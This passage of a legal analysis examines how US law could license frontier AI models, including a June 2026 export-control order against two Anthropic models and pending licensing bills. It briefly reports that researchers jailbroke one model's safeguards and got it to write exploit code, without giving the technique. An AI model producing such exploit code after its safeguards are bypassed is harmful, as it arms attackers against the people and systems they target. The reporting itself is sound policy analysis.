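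A president cannot solve this problem by ordering the FTC to issue licenses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* makes the general point that agencies carrying out an executive order must still comply with their own statutes. Its example is the Justice Department's attempt to use federal drug law to stop doctor-assisted suicide in Oregon, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006).

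The government has more freedom as a customer. It could refuse to buy AI services from any company that releases frontier models without an outside safety review. Brookings recommended this use of the government's buying power and thought the Court would find it difficult to interfere. That now looks too confident, because several appeals courts ruled against President Biden's requirement that federal contractors have their workers vaccinated, some relying on the major questions doctrine. A condition on every model a contractor trains would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge than a condition on the safety of the model the government is buying, which would be closely connected to procurement. A company could escape either condition by giving up its federal contracts.

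### Do national-security statutes escape the doctrine?

The government's best general argument is that the major questions doctrine applies only to domestic regulation. Kavanaugh made a version of this argument in his *Learning Resources* dissent. The president has some independent constitutional power over foreign affairs and national security, and Congress often wants to give him substantial flexibility there. Broad words in a security statute may therefore mean what they appear to mean. Congress cannot predict the next threat, and a president who had to wait for a specific statute might act too late. The argument fits frontier AI rather well, since a new release of a model may have a dangerous hacking ability that the previous one lacked.

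Roberts answered the emergency and foreign-affairs arguments separately. The emergency argument had already failed in *Biden v. Nebraska*, where the government had also said the statute's whole point was to allow a response to unforeseen emergencies. Roberts added, quoting Jackson's *Youngstown* concurrence, that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

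Roberts's answer on foreign affairs was narrower. The government had conceded that the president has no peacetime power to impose tariffs without Congress, so it could not rely on independent presidential authority. He expressly left aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Because only Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part of the opinion, the Court has not settled whether a security exception exists.

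For AI, the answer may depend on what the order controls. An order that kept a foreign military from getting a model would draw on powers the president shares with Congress, and Roberts's answer would not settle whether it was lawful. The government used this kind of authority under the Export Control Reform Act in June 2026. An order that required approval for all domestic training would regulate American industry, which is Congress's job in peacetime. Calling it a security measure would not change that, since Truman lost in court even though his lawyers could cite the Korean War and a steel shortage.

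Counting votes gives a similar result. If Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito accepted a security exception, the government would need two more justices. It might look to Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, because justices from that group dissented in the pandemic, power-plant and student-debt cases and were willing to interpret broad statutes generously. But none of the three would find a tariff power in IEEPA. They would probably want the government to show that licensing is a normal use of the statute, which is plausible for foreign transactions but hard to show for domestic ones.

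### Wording that would remove the problem

A new statute could remove the major questions problem fairly easily, at least for its central provision, by expressly requiring a license. Federal drug law forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect, so no drug company could seriously argue that Congress failed to authorize licensing. An AI statute could likewise say that no person may deploy a covered model without the Secretary's prior approval. If Congress also wanted to control training, it would need to say so, because a court would be unlikely to read a law about release as granting power over training.

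The tariff statutes that Roberts contrasted with IEEPA are another guide to drafting an AI licensing statute. They use words such as "duty", cap the rate or duration of a tariff in several cases, and often require an investigation or hearing first. An AI statute with the same features would name the power to refuse, condition, suspend and revoke a license, instead of leaving an official to infer it from a general power to "oversee" developers. It would define a covered model by a numerical threshold and state how far the agency may change it. Under *Loper Bright*, an express power to define technical terms would also protect the agency's later choices better than silence would. Clear wording would not settle whether Congress can constitutionally delegate so much.

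The 2026 proposals vary in how clearly they grant such powers. The MONITOR Act's approval system covers release, so its regulator could not safely rely on it to license training. The July FRONTIER text does not give the regulator power to withhold registration over safety concerns. The SAFE draft carries the most legal risk, because a ban on fully automated AI research would depend on a broad reading of the agency's power to set "bounds" on the growth of capabilities. A court might agree that a bound can be set at zero, or it might read "bounds" narrowly, as the Supreme Court read "modify" in the student-debt case, Biden v. Nebraska. If the sponsors want the agency to be able to ban that research, they should write the ban into the bill.

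Political pressure works against this advice. Justice Antonin Scalia called the Telecommunications Act of 1996 a "model of ambiguity", and the Brookings paper, whose writers had worked on the Act, recalls that the ambiguity was essential to getting the votes. A bill may pass more easily if one member of Congress can read a phrase as creating a modest testing program and another can read it as granting a power to stop dangerous research. Under the major questions doctrine, though, the agency would probably be able to run only the modest testing program.

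## The June 2026 export-control order and the voluntary reviews that followed

Export-control law is the older authority that the government has used to take frontier models off the market. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export civilian goods, software or technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, and until 2026 its AI work was almost entirely chip controls. In June 2026, the department required a license for two of Anthropic's Claude models, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

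### From the executive order to the end of the controls

Trump signed the order on June 2, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

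Under the order's disclaimer, nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This only stops officials from citing that section as a source of licensing power. Another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, and a third denies private parties any right to enforce the order. A company therefore could not have used the disclaimer to stop the Commerce Department from turning to export law.

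Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, the letter required a license before any foreign national anywhere could have access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, unless they were permanent residents. The letter cited an unacceptable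 risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but gave no evidence for it.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. As a result, an order about foreign access also cut off Americans, who do not need an export license to use software in the United States.

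The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable's safeguards, a technique known as a jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had turned up only a few minor flaws that the government already knew about. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but it is specific enough for others to check.

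More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and on June 26 Lutnick partly lifted them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 without a license and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

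He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. The company had also promised designated agencies expanded access to important future models before release. Lutnick wrote in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Export officials normally approve a shipment to a particular customer, but Lutnick described approving a product after its maker had changed it.

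### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a notice telling one company that it now needs an export license for a named item. BIS can send one without first proposing a rule or taking public comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often as a first step toward a public rule. This letter was unusual because its ban covered every foreign national in the world.

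Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, which directs the Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies. It allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that a license is required, which seems to describe the June 12 letter. But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* shows that subsection (a) requires an interagency process with a period for public comment. An interim control may come before the final regulation but, on a plain reading, only after the technology has been identified.

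Within a week, four House members from both parties raised this problem in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether Commerce had followed the statutory process and, if not, what entitled the department to skip it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. His reason was that is-informed letters, unlike license applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. That may be correct for is-informed letters in general, but it does not answer the objection under section 4817, which makes interagency work a condition of the power itself. Commerce did ask for public comment in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but it would be a stretch to treat that list as identifying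 two models released in 2026.

The Secretary also may not use this part of section 4817 to control anything that the Berman Amendment, which protects informational materials, exempts. Commentators have tended to miss this exception. Harvard Law Review described the amendment's protection as a limit that the export regulations lack. If a chatbot or its answers are informational materials, the first ground fails for the same reason that an order under IEEPA would.

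The second ground is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which does not depend on any earlier identification. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau require a license for "specific exports" of any item covered by the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. These include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. Applications are presumptively denied, so a requirement to apply for a license is close to an order to stop.

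Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this finding of risk some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using such a finding to impose a worldwide requirement. The government could argue that a narrower order would have been useless, because a Chinese officer can open an account through a company in Singapore. That is a fair point about enforcement, but accepting it would let BIS impose a worldwide ban on almost any online product with a military use, and the regulation's list of countries would have no effect.

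### Is a prompt to a hosted model an export?

Both grounds cover only exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A company that offers a hosted model keeps the software on its own or a cloud provider's servers, and users send prompts and receive answers over the internet. The central legal question about the June order is whether the company has exported anything.

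BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include both sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The rules treat such a release as an export to that person's home country and call it a deemed export. Under CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with that person orally or in writing. For a French user in Paris, Commerce must therefore show that something it controls left the country, while for a French student in Boston it must show that the student saw or received controlled technology.

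Model weights fit these definitions best. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so sending a copy to Paris would look like an ordinary export. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added some weights to the list of controlled items, although the Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would be rescinded. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. As Rozenshtein pointed out, a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers the company might need to fix the jailbreak.

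Even for those employees, the answer is not quite certain. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run but people cannot readily understand. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. A company could reply that weights are just as unreadable as object code, and that object code also gives its holder a working program.

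Users receive a model's outputs but not its weights. Rozenshtein suggested that some outputs may be controlled technology, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote a working attack for a user in Paris, the company would have sent that information abroad, whether or not the user had seen the model's inner workings.

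This theory covers only dangerous answers, not the great majority of what people ask a chatbot to do. Lutnick's letter, however, named the two models without identifying any category of answers or any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. The government would have to defend the ban on all foreign use as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The disputed jailbreak is therefore legally important, because if many weaker models on the market could produce the same material, cutting off these two would have prevented very little.

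The letter's broadest theory is that access to the model is itself an export, whatever the user asks. The main difficulty for this theory is BIS's own past guidance. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found these opinions still posted on the bureau's website. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge may give weight to a position an agency has held for that long, and this one favors Anthropic.

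Commerce's best reply relies on distillation, in which a rival laboratory sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can copy much of the original's ability this way without seeing its weights. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The government could argue that if answers can transfer a model's abilities, selling answers is a slow way of exporting the model.

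Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to object code. An engineer can sometimes work backward from object code to the source code, yet giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export. The possibility of extraction alone therefore does not amount to a release. The analogy works well for the student in Boston, but it is weaker for the user in Paris because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code abroad can still require a license. Even so, the user in Paris has not received the program in any form. A distilled copy is also a different model with different weights, so the original's technology has arguably not been transferred. A rule limiting bulk queries from suspected distillers would address the danger much more directly than a ban on a Canadian accountant's use of Fable.

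The regulations exempt published software, and Harvard Law Review suggested that Fable might qualify because so many people used it. But to rely on that exemption, Anthropic would have to argue that offering access to a model amounts to distributing it, which would conflict with its stronger argument that offering access doesn't distribute anything.

Congress has been considering the same gap. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would add remote access to the activities BIS may license, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, said in his office's *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026) that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of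 items". The bill was still awaiting Senate action in late June, when FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

A vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about existing law. The vote would count for more if a court applied the major questions doctrine.

On November 15, BIS meanwhile issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop buyers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, described it as closing a loophole that had let Chinese companies use chips they could not buy. If courts accept that BIS may control the remote use of a chip under existing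 law, the government's argument about remote use of a model will be considerably stronger than it was in June, although a rule about hardware does not settle the status of a hosted model.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework for the June order at least "facially plausible", while Harvard Law Review called its backing "novel and uncertain". They disagree less than those phrases suggest. Both accept that Commerce can control weights, and Rozenshtein, writing on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, also doubted that remote use counts as an export. Given the letter's text, the Harvard view seems better, and a court would probably have found that the order went too far in covering ordinary users. A customer had sued, but no court had reached that question when Lutnick withdrew the controls.

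Commerce could strengthen the legal basis for a future order without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS publish a control in its temporary category for items not yet on the main list, and state the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models the rule covered, but BIS would still have to explain why access to a model is an export.

### Reviews without a license requirement

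On the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process, and said this kind of review was not sustainable. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

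No statute or order prevented OpenAI from ignoring the government's request and releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. The government had at most the power to block the model after release. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening. The next month, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what authority the government had to make a laboratory come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June 2 order.

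In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress argued that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it first and when the public gets it, and that these powers together amount to licensing. It worried that a president could give one political party early access or hold back a favored company's competitor without outsiders knowing. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), which is mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, also called the June order the start of a de facto licensing regime. It argued that even a justified decision would have rested on powers that Congress never designed for frontier AI.

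The label accurately describes how developers behave, but it can hide a legal disadvantage for them. Under a licensing statute, a company applies, is judged against a standard and can challenge the decision in court. A company that delays a release at an official's request has no decision to challenge. The arrangement is also growing. In October, President Trump announced a federal AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. The deadline for hiring its outside auditors is December 31. If developers come to need a favorable report from those auditors before a launch, the auditors will be private parties doing much of a licensing agency's work without a licensing statute.

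### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may make requests of companies, argue with them, criticize them and warn them, but the First Amendment forbids officials to use threats to suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban. The Supreme Court established this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a case about a Rhode Island commission that tried to protect young people from indecent books. The commission, which had no power to ban books or fine sellers, sent a distributor lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what he had done. The distributor stopped selling the books, and four publishers sued.

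Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice. The Court looked at what happened in practice and found a system of informal censorship, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to a regulator with power over the companies it addressed. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, had told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices allowed the claim to proceed. The test is whether the official's conduct could reasonably be understood in context as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the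 listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

A developer would have a decent case on those four factors. BIS regulates the industry, Kessler referred to consequences in a public hearing, and the Anthropic order had shown what they might be. Altman's message suggests that OpenAI limited its release reluctantly.

But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, so the claim depends on whether releasing a model is speech, and also on the official's purpose. Vullo was free to enforce insurance law against Lloyd's, and the alleged wrong was using that power to punish the NRA's advocacy. An official who asks for a delay because a model can break into hospital networks is not obviously trying to suppress anyone's views. If Commerce has no power over remote access, its threat may still be unlawful, but the natural objection would be that the agency exceeded its statutory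 authority.

Anthropic could point to better evidence of a bad motive than OpenAI. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had then put it on a national-security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated after the June 12 order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This evidence does not prove that Lutnick acted to punish Anthropic, since the Amazon report gave him a separate reason, but it would help a court infer retaliation if that reason proved weak.

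Users would find it harder to sue than developers would. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court held that people who said federal officials had pressured social-media companies into removing their posts lacked standing, largely because the companies had their own reasons for removing them. A user who could not use GPT-5.6 in its first weeks would face the same difficulty, because OpenAI also tests its models and sometimes staggers their release for its own reasons. The clearest violation would be a demand about content, for example if an official cleared a model only after its developer changed how it answered questions about the president. To win, the developer would have to prove that the official had made the demand and be willing to sue an agency whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

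## How much Congress may delegate to a licensing agency

A statute could replace these informal reviews, but the Constitution limits what Congress can put in it. Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, so one of those powers must cover training an AI model. Congress must also make the basic policy choices itself. A company that lost a license would probably argue that the statute failed both requirements. The argument about listed powers is weak for almost any frontier model. The argument about delegation is strong against some of the pending clauses and nearly hopeless against others.

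### Training a model inside one company

Congress would rely on the Commerce Clause, which lets it regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Selling chatbot subscriptions across the country is plainly commerce. The case is harder for a laboratory that trains a model in its own data center and uses it only to help its own researchers.

In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could prohibit people from growing marijuana at home for medical use, even where state law allowed it. Diane Monson had grown six cannabis plants at her home in California, and federal agents destroyed them. She and another patient, Angel Raich, argued that Congress had no power over marijuana that nobody bought or sold and that never left the state. The Court held that Congress may regulate local economic activity if it has a rational basis for thinking that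 all such activity, added together, substantially affects an interstate market. Congress could reasonably worry that home-grown marijuana might leak into the illegal market.

Federal regulation of an in-house frontier model is easier to justify than regulation of the six homegrown marijuana plants in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). The model's developer buys chips, electricity and labor in national markets and uses the model to improve products it sells, and a thief could steal the weights and sell them abroad. A university that trained a model purely for research could cite *United States v. Lopez* (1995), which struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. But spending millions of dollars on computing looks much more like economic activity than carrying a gun does.

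The other modern limit comes from *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the challenge to the 2010 health-care law. Five justices concluded that the Commerce Clause did not let Congress make uninsured people buy insurance, because the power to regulate commerce does not include a power to force people into it. The Court upheld the requirement as a tax. A licensing law binds only companies that choose to train models. The FRONTIER Act forces the largest developers to buy an auditor's services, but they are already in the business that the auditor examines.

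The July text of the FRONTIER Act, now in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the words "interstate or foreign commerce" in its definitions of a developer, a foundation model, deployment and development spending. Lawyers call such words a jurisdictional element. Such an element requires the government to prove a link to commerce in each case, which makes it hard to argue that the law exceeds Congress's power. The gun law in *Lopez* had no such element. Congress added one afterward, and federal appeals courts have upheld the revised law.

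The Supreme Court reads "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce". In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), it explained that only the second phrase signals that Congress is using its full power over commerce. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers a model's development and internal use, but a foundation model must be one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer could argue that a half-trained model on its own servers has not been made available or used in commerce, so the Secretary cannot stop the training. The government could usually reply that engineers in one state were working on servers in another. It would have more trouble with a laboratory that kept its staff and servers on one campus. Adding "or affecting" after "in" would remove the problem.

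The licensing bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 borrows its definition of interstate commerce from federal gun law, which excludes commerce between two places in one state that passes through another. A prompt sent from San Diego to a server in San Jose might therefore not count as interstate commerce under the bill, even if the network carried it through Nevada.

### The intelligible principle test

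Article I of the Constitution vests "all legislative Powers herein granted" in Congress. When agencies write binding rules under a statute, the Supreme Court has asked whether Congress gave them enough guidance. A strict reading of Article I would forbid most modern regulation, since agencies write thousands of these rules a year.

The usual test for a delegation comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), which held that Congress may leave a decision to others if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for them to follow. A 1922 statute let the president raise or lower a tariff to offset the difference between foreign and American production costs. An importer of barium dioxide, whose rate had risen from four cents a pound to six, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. Chief Justice William Howard Taft rejected the argument because Congress had chosen the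 policy of equalizing costs and left the president to find out what the costs were.

The Court has found this principle missing twice, both times in 1935 and in the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal statute. *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* concerned a section that let the president ban interstate shipments of oil pumped above state quotas. The Court found nothing in the statute about when he should do so. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, the Court reversed the criminal convictions of Brooklyn poultry dealers who had broken a "code of fair competition". The president could approve such codes for nearly any industry, and the statute never defined fair competition. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, who had dissented in the oil case, called this "delegation running riot" and concurred in the reversal.

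The Court has not struck down a grant of power to the executive branch on this ground since then. It upheld a power to license radio stations in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" in 1943 and a power to set "fair and equitable" wartime prices in 1944. The Court read each standard, which may sound empty on its own, together with the purpose and background of its statute.

*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) is more useful for safety regulation. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. A lower court had objected that the statute did not specify how much harm is too much. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress need not specify this. He added that Congress must give more guidance when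 it delegates more power. An agency may need no guidance to decide which grain elevators count as "country elevators", but it needs substantial guidance to set limits that affect the whole economy. Scalia also rejected the lower court's view that an agency could cure an unconstitutional delegation by interpreting the statute narrowly. An AI regulator therefore could not make an open-ended licensing power constitutional by promising to use it sparingly.

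The Supreme Court nearly changed the nondelegation doctrine in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had let the attorney general decide how a registration law applied to people who had committed sex offenses before the law passed. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices, read the law as requiring registration as soon as feasible, which left the attorney general little discretion. Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote to uphold the law but said he would reconsider the doctrine if a majority wanted to. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had not taken part, but a few months later he wrote that Gorsuch's ideas might deserve further thought, so five justices seemed open to reconsidering the doctrine.

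### *Consumers' Research* and the present rule

The Court next took up the question in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), and no majority formed for a stricter rule. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telephone companies pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their contribution every quarter. Consumers' Research, a conservative nonprofit, argued that Congress had let an agency decide the size of a tax.

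The Court upheld the fund by six votes to three. According to Kagan's majority opinion, Congress must make clear the general policy the agency is to pursue and the limits of its authority. These standards must let courts and the public tell whether the agency has followed them. The telecommunications statute met this test because it described which services the fund may support and required "sufficient" contributions. Kagan read "sufficient" to mean that the FCC must raise enough to fund the program but no more than it needs. The challengers wanted a numerical cap, but she saw little point in requiring one, because Congress could comply by setting a meaninglessly high number.

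Kavanaugh joined the majority and wrote separately to defend the intelligible principle test. In his view, *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine already address much of the concern about agency overreach, because they stop agencies from stretching vague statutes. He also thought the nondelegation doctrine has even less force in national security and foreign policy. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurrence concerned delegation to private bodies. Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented, arguing that Congress must set a tax's rate or otherwise cap what the agency may collect, and that words such as "essential" and "sufficient" did neither.

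Under the ruling, a broad safety standard in an AI statute will usually survive if a judge can identify its purpose and its outer limit. The limit is more likely to be the problem, because almost any AI bill has the obvious purpose of preventing disasters, but several current proposals give officials powers with no clear limit.

### What nuclear licensing shows

Nuclear power licensing is the closest parallel to the AI licensing bills. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the government license commercial reactors for applicants who agree to observe the agency's safety standards "to protect health and to minimize danger to life or property". The government must refuse a license that would be "inimical" to national security or to public health and safety. Congress left nearly everything else, including how safe a reactor must be, to the agency, then the Atomic Energy Commission.

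In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the commission's decision that reactor owners need not design against enemy attack. Florida Power & Light wanted to build two reactors at Turkey Point, south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a local resident, argued that the commission should consider whether the reactors could withstand an attack from Cuba. Judge Carl McGowan described the licensing scheme as "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave the agency and how little it restricted the agency's methods.

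Supporters of AI licensing can fairly cite *Siegel* as evidence that courts will tolerate a very broad safety standard for a dangerous technology. But it is not a nondelegation ruling, because Siegel was arguing about what the statute required, and the court did not have to decide whether Congress had delegated too much. The court's phrase "virtually unique" also suggests that the judges saw nuclear power as an exception. The government had a monopoly on the technology before 1954, so the Act opened the field to private companies. Private companies built the AI industry, so a licensing requirement would take away a freedom they already have.

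Mark and Scher proposed nuclear licensing as a model for AI partly because it requires approval both to build a reactor and to operate one, which would correspond to training and release. They cited flexible agency rulemaking as one reason that approval rules would be constitutionally sound. That flexibility makes such a system workable, but challengers would attack it under the nondelegation doctrine.

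### The clauses from safest to riskiest

The clause letting the Under Secretary raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds is the safest of the clauses. Each threshold must be set at the level "best calculated" to include models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not. The bill lists factors to consider, such as inflation and advances in hardware, and delays any change for at least 180 days. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* fairly calls the rulemaking power "narrow". A higher threshold only frees companies from duties, so the developers most likely to sue would have no reason to.

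The clause is safe in court partly because it lets the Under Secretary only raise the threshold, but that limit also makes it weak policy. More efficient training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, so over time a dangerous model may take fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The bill tells the Under Secretary to take this trend into account but does not allow a lower threshold.

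The same bill's safety standard, under which a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, also looks secure against a nondelegation challenge. The Under Secretary would use the standard to decide which auditors to license. She or he would have to revoke an auditor's license if models it approved failed the standard, unless the auditor had caught the problem and the developer ignored its advice. *Whitman* does not require Congress to say how much risk is too much, which answers the likely objection that the bill has no method for weighing benefits against deaths. The bill also defines the type of harm in more detail than the Clean Air Act does, giving figures for deaths and property damage.

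In the 1980 benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, the Supreme Court considered a law that told the Labor Department to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". Justice William Rehnquist, in a concurrence no other justice joined, would have struck down that instruction because Congress had avoided the hard question of whether to trade lives against cost. With the FRONTIER Act, Congress would at least answer that question by telling the decision-maker to make the trade, though a judge might dislike the answer.

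The AI Kill Switch Act's yearly update of who and what it covers is less secure. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the list of factors that the Secretary of Homeland Security must weigh ends with "such other factors as the Secretary determines relevant". The clause lists factors but sets no goal for the new definitions, and it does not stop the Secretary from replacing the $100 million computing threshold with one of $10,000.

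A court would probably uphold the clause by reading it narrowly, as Kagan did with the statute in *Gundy*. "Update" suggests keeping a definition current, not replacing it, and the rest of the section shows that Congress wanted to ensure that powerful commercial systems could be shut down. The exemption for personal, academic and noncommercial use also limits what the Secretary can cover. Coverage has fairly modest consequences until an incident occurs, since the main duties are to maintain the ability to shut a system down and to report incidents. Congress could fix most of the delegation problem by adding a sentence telling the Secretary to cover only systems that could cause a listed incident.

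The SAFE AI draft's "bounds" on the growth of capabilities would give officials more power over the industry. The clause that Hashim and colleagues quote also covers inputs to development, which presumably include computing power, so CAISI could limit the size of training runs as well as the capabilities of the resulting models. Developers would have to "specify" the bounds as well as obey them, which leaves some doubt about who sets them. If each company proposes its own limits and must then keep to them, the requirement resembles a duty to follow a safety plan. If CAISI sets the limits, it decides how fast one of the country's largest industries may advance.

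*Whitman* would require substantial guidance for a decision of that size. The word "bounds" gives none, so the government would have to find a policy in the draft's safety standards and its stated aim of preventing unacceptable danger, which may be enough. Representative Sara Jacobs has said that the act is "built to adapt as the technology changes", and courts accept that Congress cannot predict technical detail. But a company limited to a 20 percent yearly increase in capability could fairly ask why the limit was not 10 or 200 percent. The draft should require CAISI to tie each limit to a named risk, such as a model gaining abilities faster than evaluators can test for them.

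The riskiest clause is the Ban Superintelligence Act's open-ended power to define "advanced" AI, which is backed by criminal penalties. According to Wilkins, the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison, and individual employees could be barred from the industry for ten. By this account, one official would decide which activities require a permit, and a person could be imprisoned for wrongly predicting what that official would decide next.

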